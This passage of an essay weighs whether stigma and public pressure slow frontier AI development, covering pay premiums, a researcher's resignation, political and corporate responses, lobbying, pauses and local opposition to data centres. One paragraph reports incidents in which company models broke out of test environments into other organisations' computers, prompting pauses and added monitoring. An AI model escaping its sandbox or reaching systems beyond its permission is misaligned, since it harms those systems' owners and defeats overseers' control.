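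High pay at AI companies does not show that stigma is already working, because companies also pay more when they are growing quickly and competing for the same few people. To tell the difference, one would need to know whether equally skilled researchers turn down these jobs more often than they used to, and whether they ask for more money than they would accept for similar work elsewhere.

Workers demand a premium for immoral work only if they think it is immoral, or at least mind that others do. Many AI researchers think they are preventing a worse outcome, so they may need no extra pay. Higher wages are even less likely to deter founders, who pay them mostly with investors' money.

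### What the pressure has changed

Coxon's post drew far more attention from politicians than earlier resignations had. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

Company leaders also changed what they said, though Coxon cannot have caused all of it. On the Sunday before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build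 the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

A company can make public statements more easily than it can delay a product. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of calling for one thing in public and paying lobbyists to work against it. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious accidents.

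OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work during the summer, and in the autumn OpenAI delayed a model over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). But the summer pauses followed incidents in which the companies' models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* says the companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The risk of lawsuits and new regulation gives a company good reason to do this even if nobody thinks less of it.

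Nolan attributes the pauses partly to concern among the companies' own staff, which had also produced the July letter. This is probably the best evidence that social pressure slowed anything, because a company cannot easily ignore more than a thousand people it depends on. But the letter followed some of the same incidents as the pauses, so it is hard to separate the effect of the staff's disapproval from that of the incidents that caused it.

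The delays were also short. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, a month after the letter. It released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to that public model, in November. The pressure may have pushed these dates back, but nobody has shown that it did, or that it made the models safer.

Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of the public obstructing the industry. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict building. This was months before Coxon resigned, and most opponents did not need to think that anyone at an AI company was a bad person. They could go to a planning meeting or press a governor, and their objections counted whether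 or not the developers felt ashamed.

However, companies can build elsewhere, and Yudkowsky warns that a superintelligence in another country would be just as dangerous. National leaders may also resist a slowdown for fear of losing to a rival. On the day Axios reported Coxon's departure, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".
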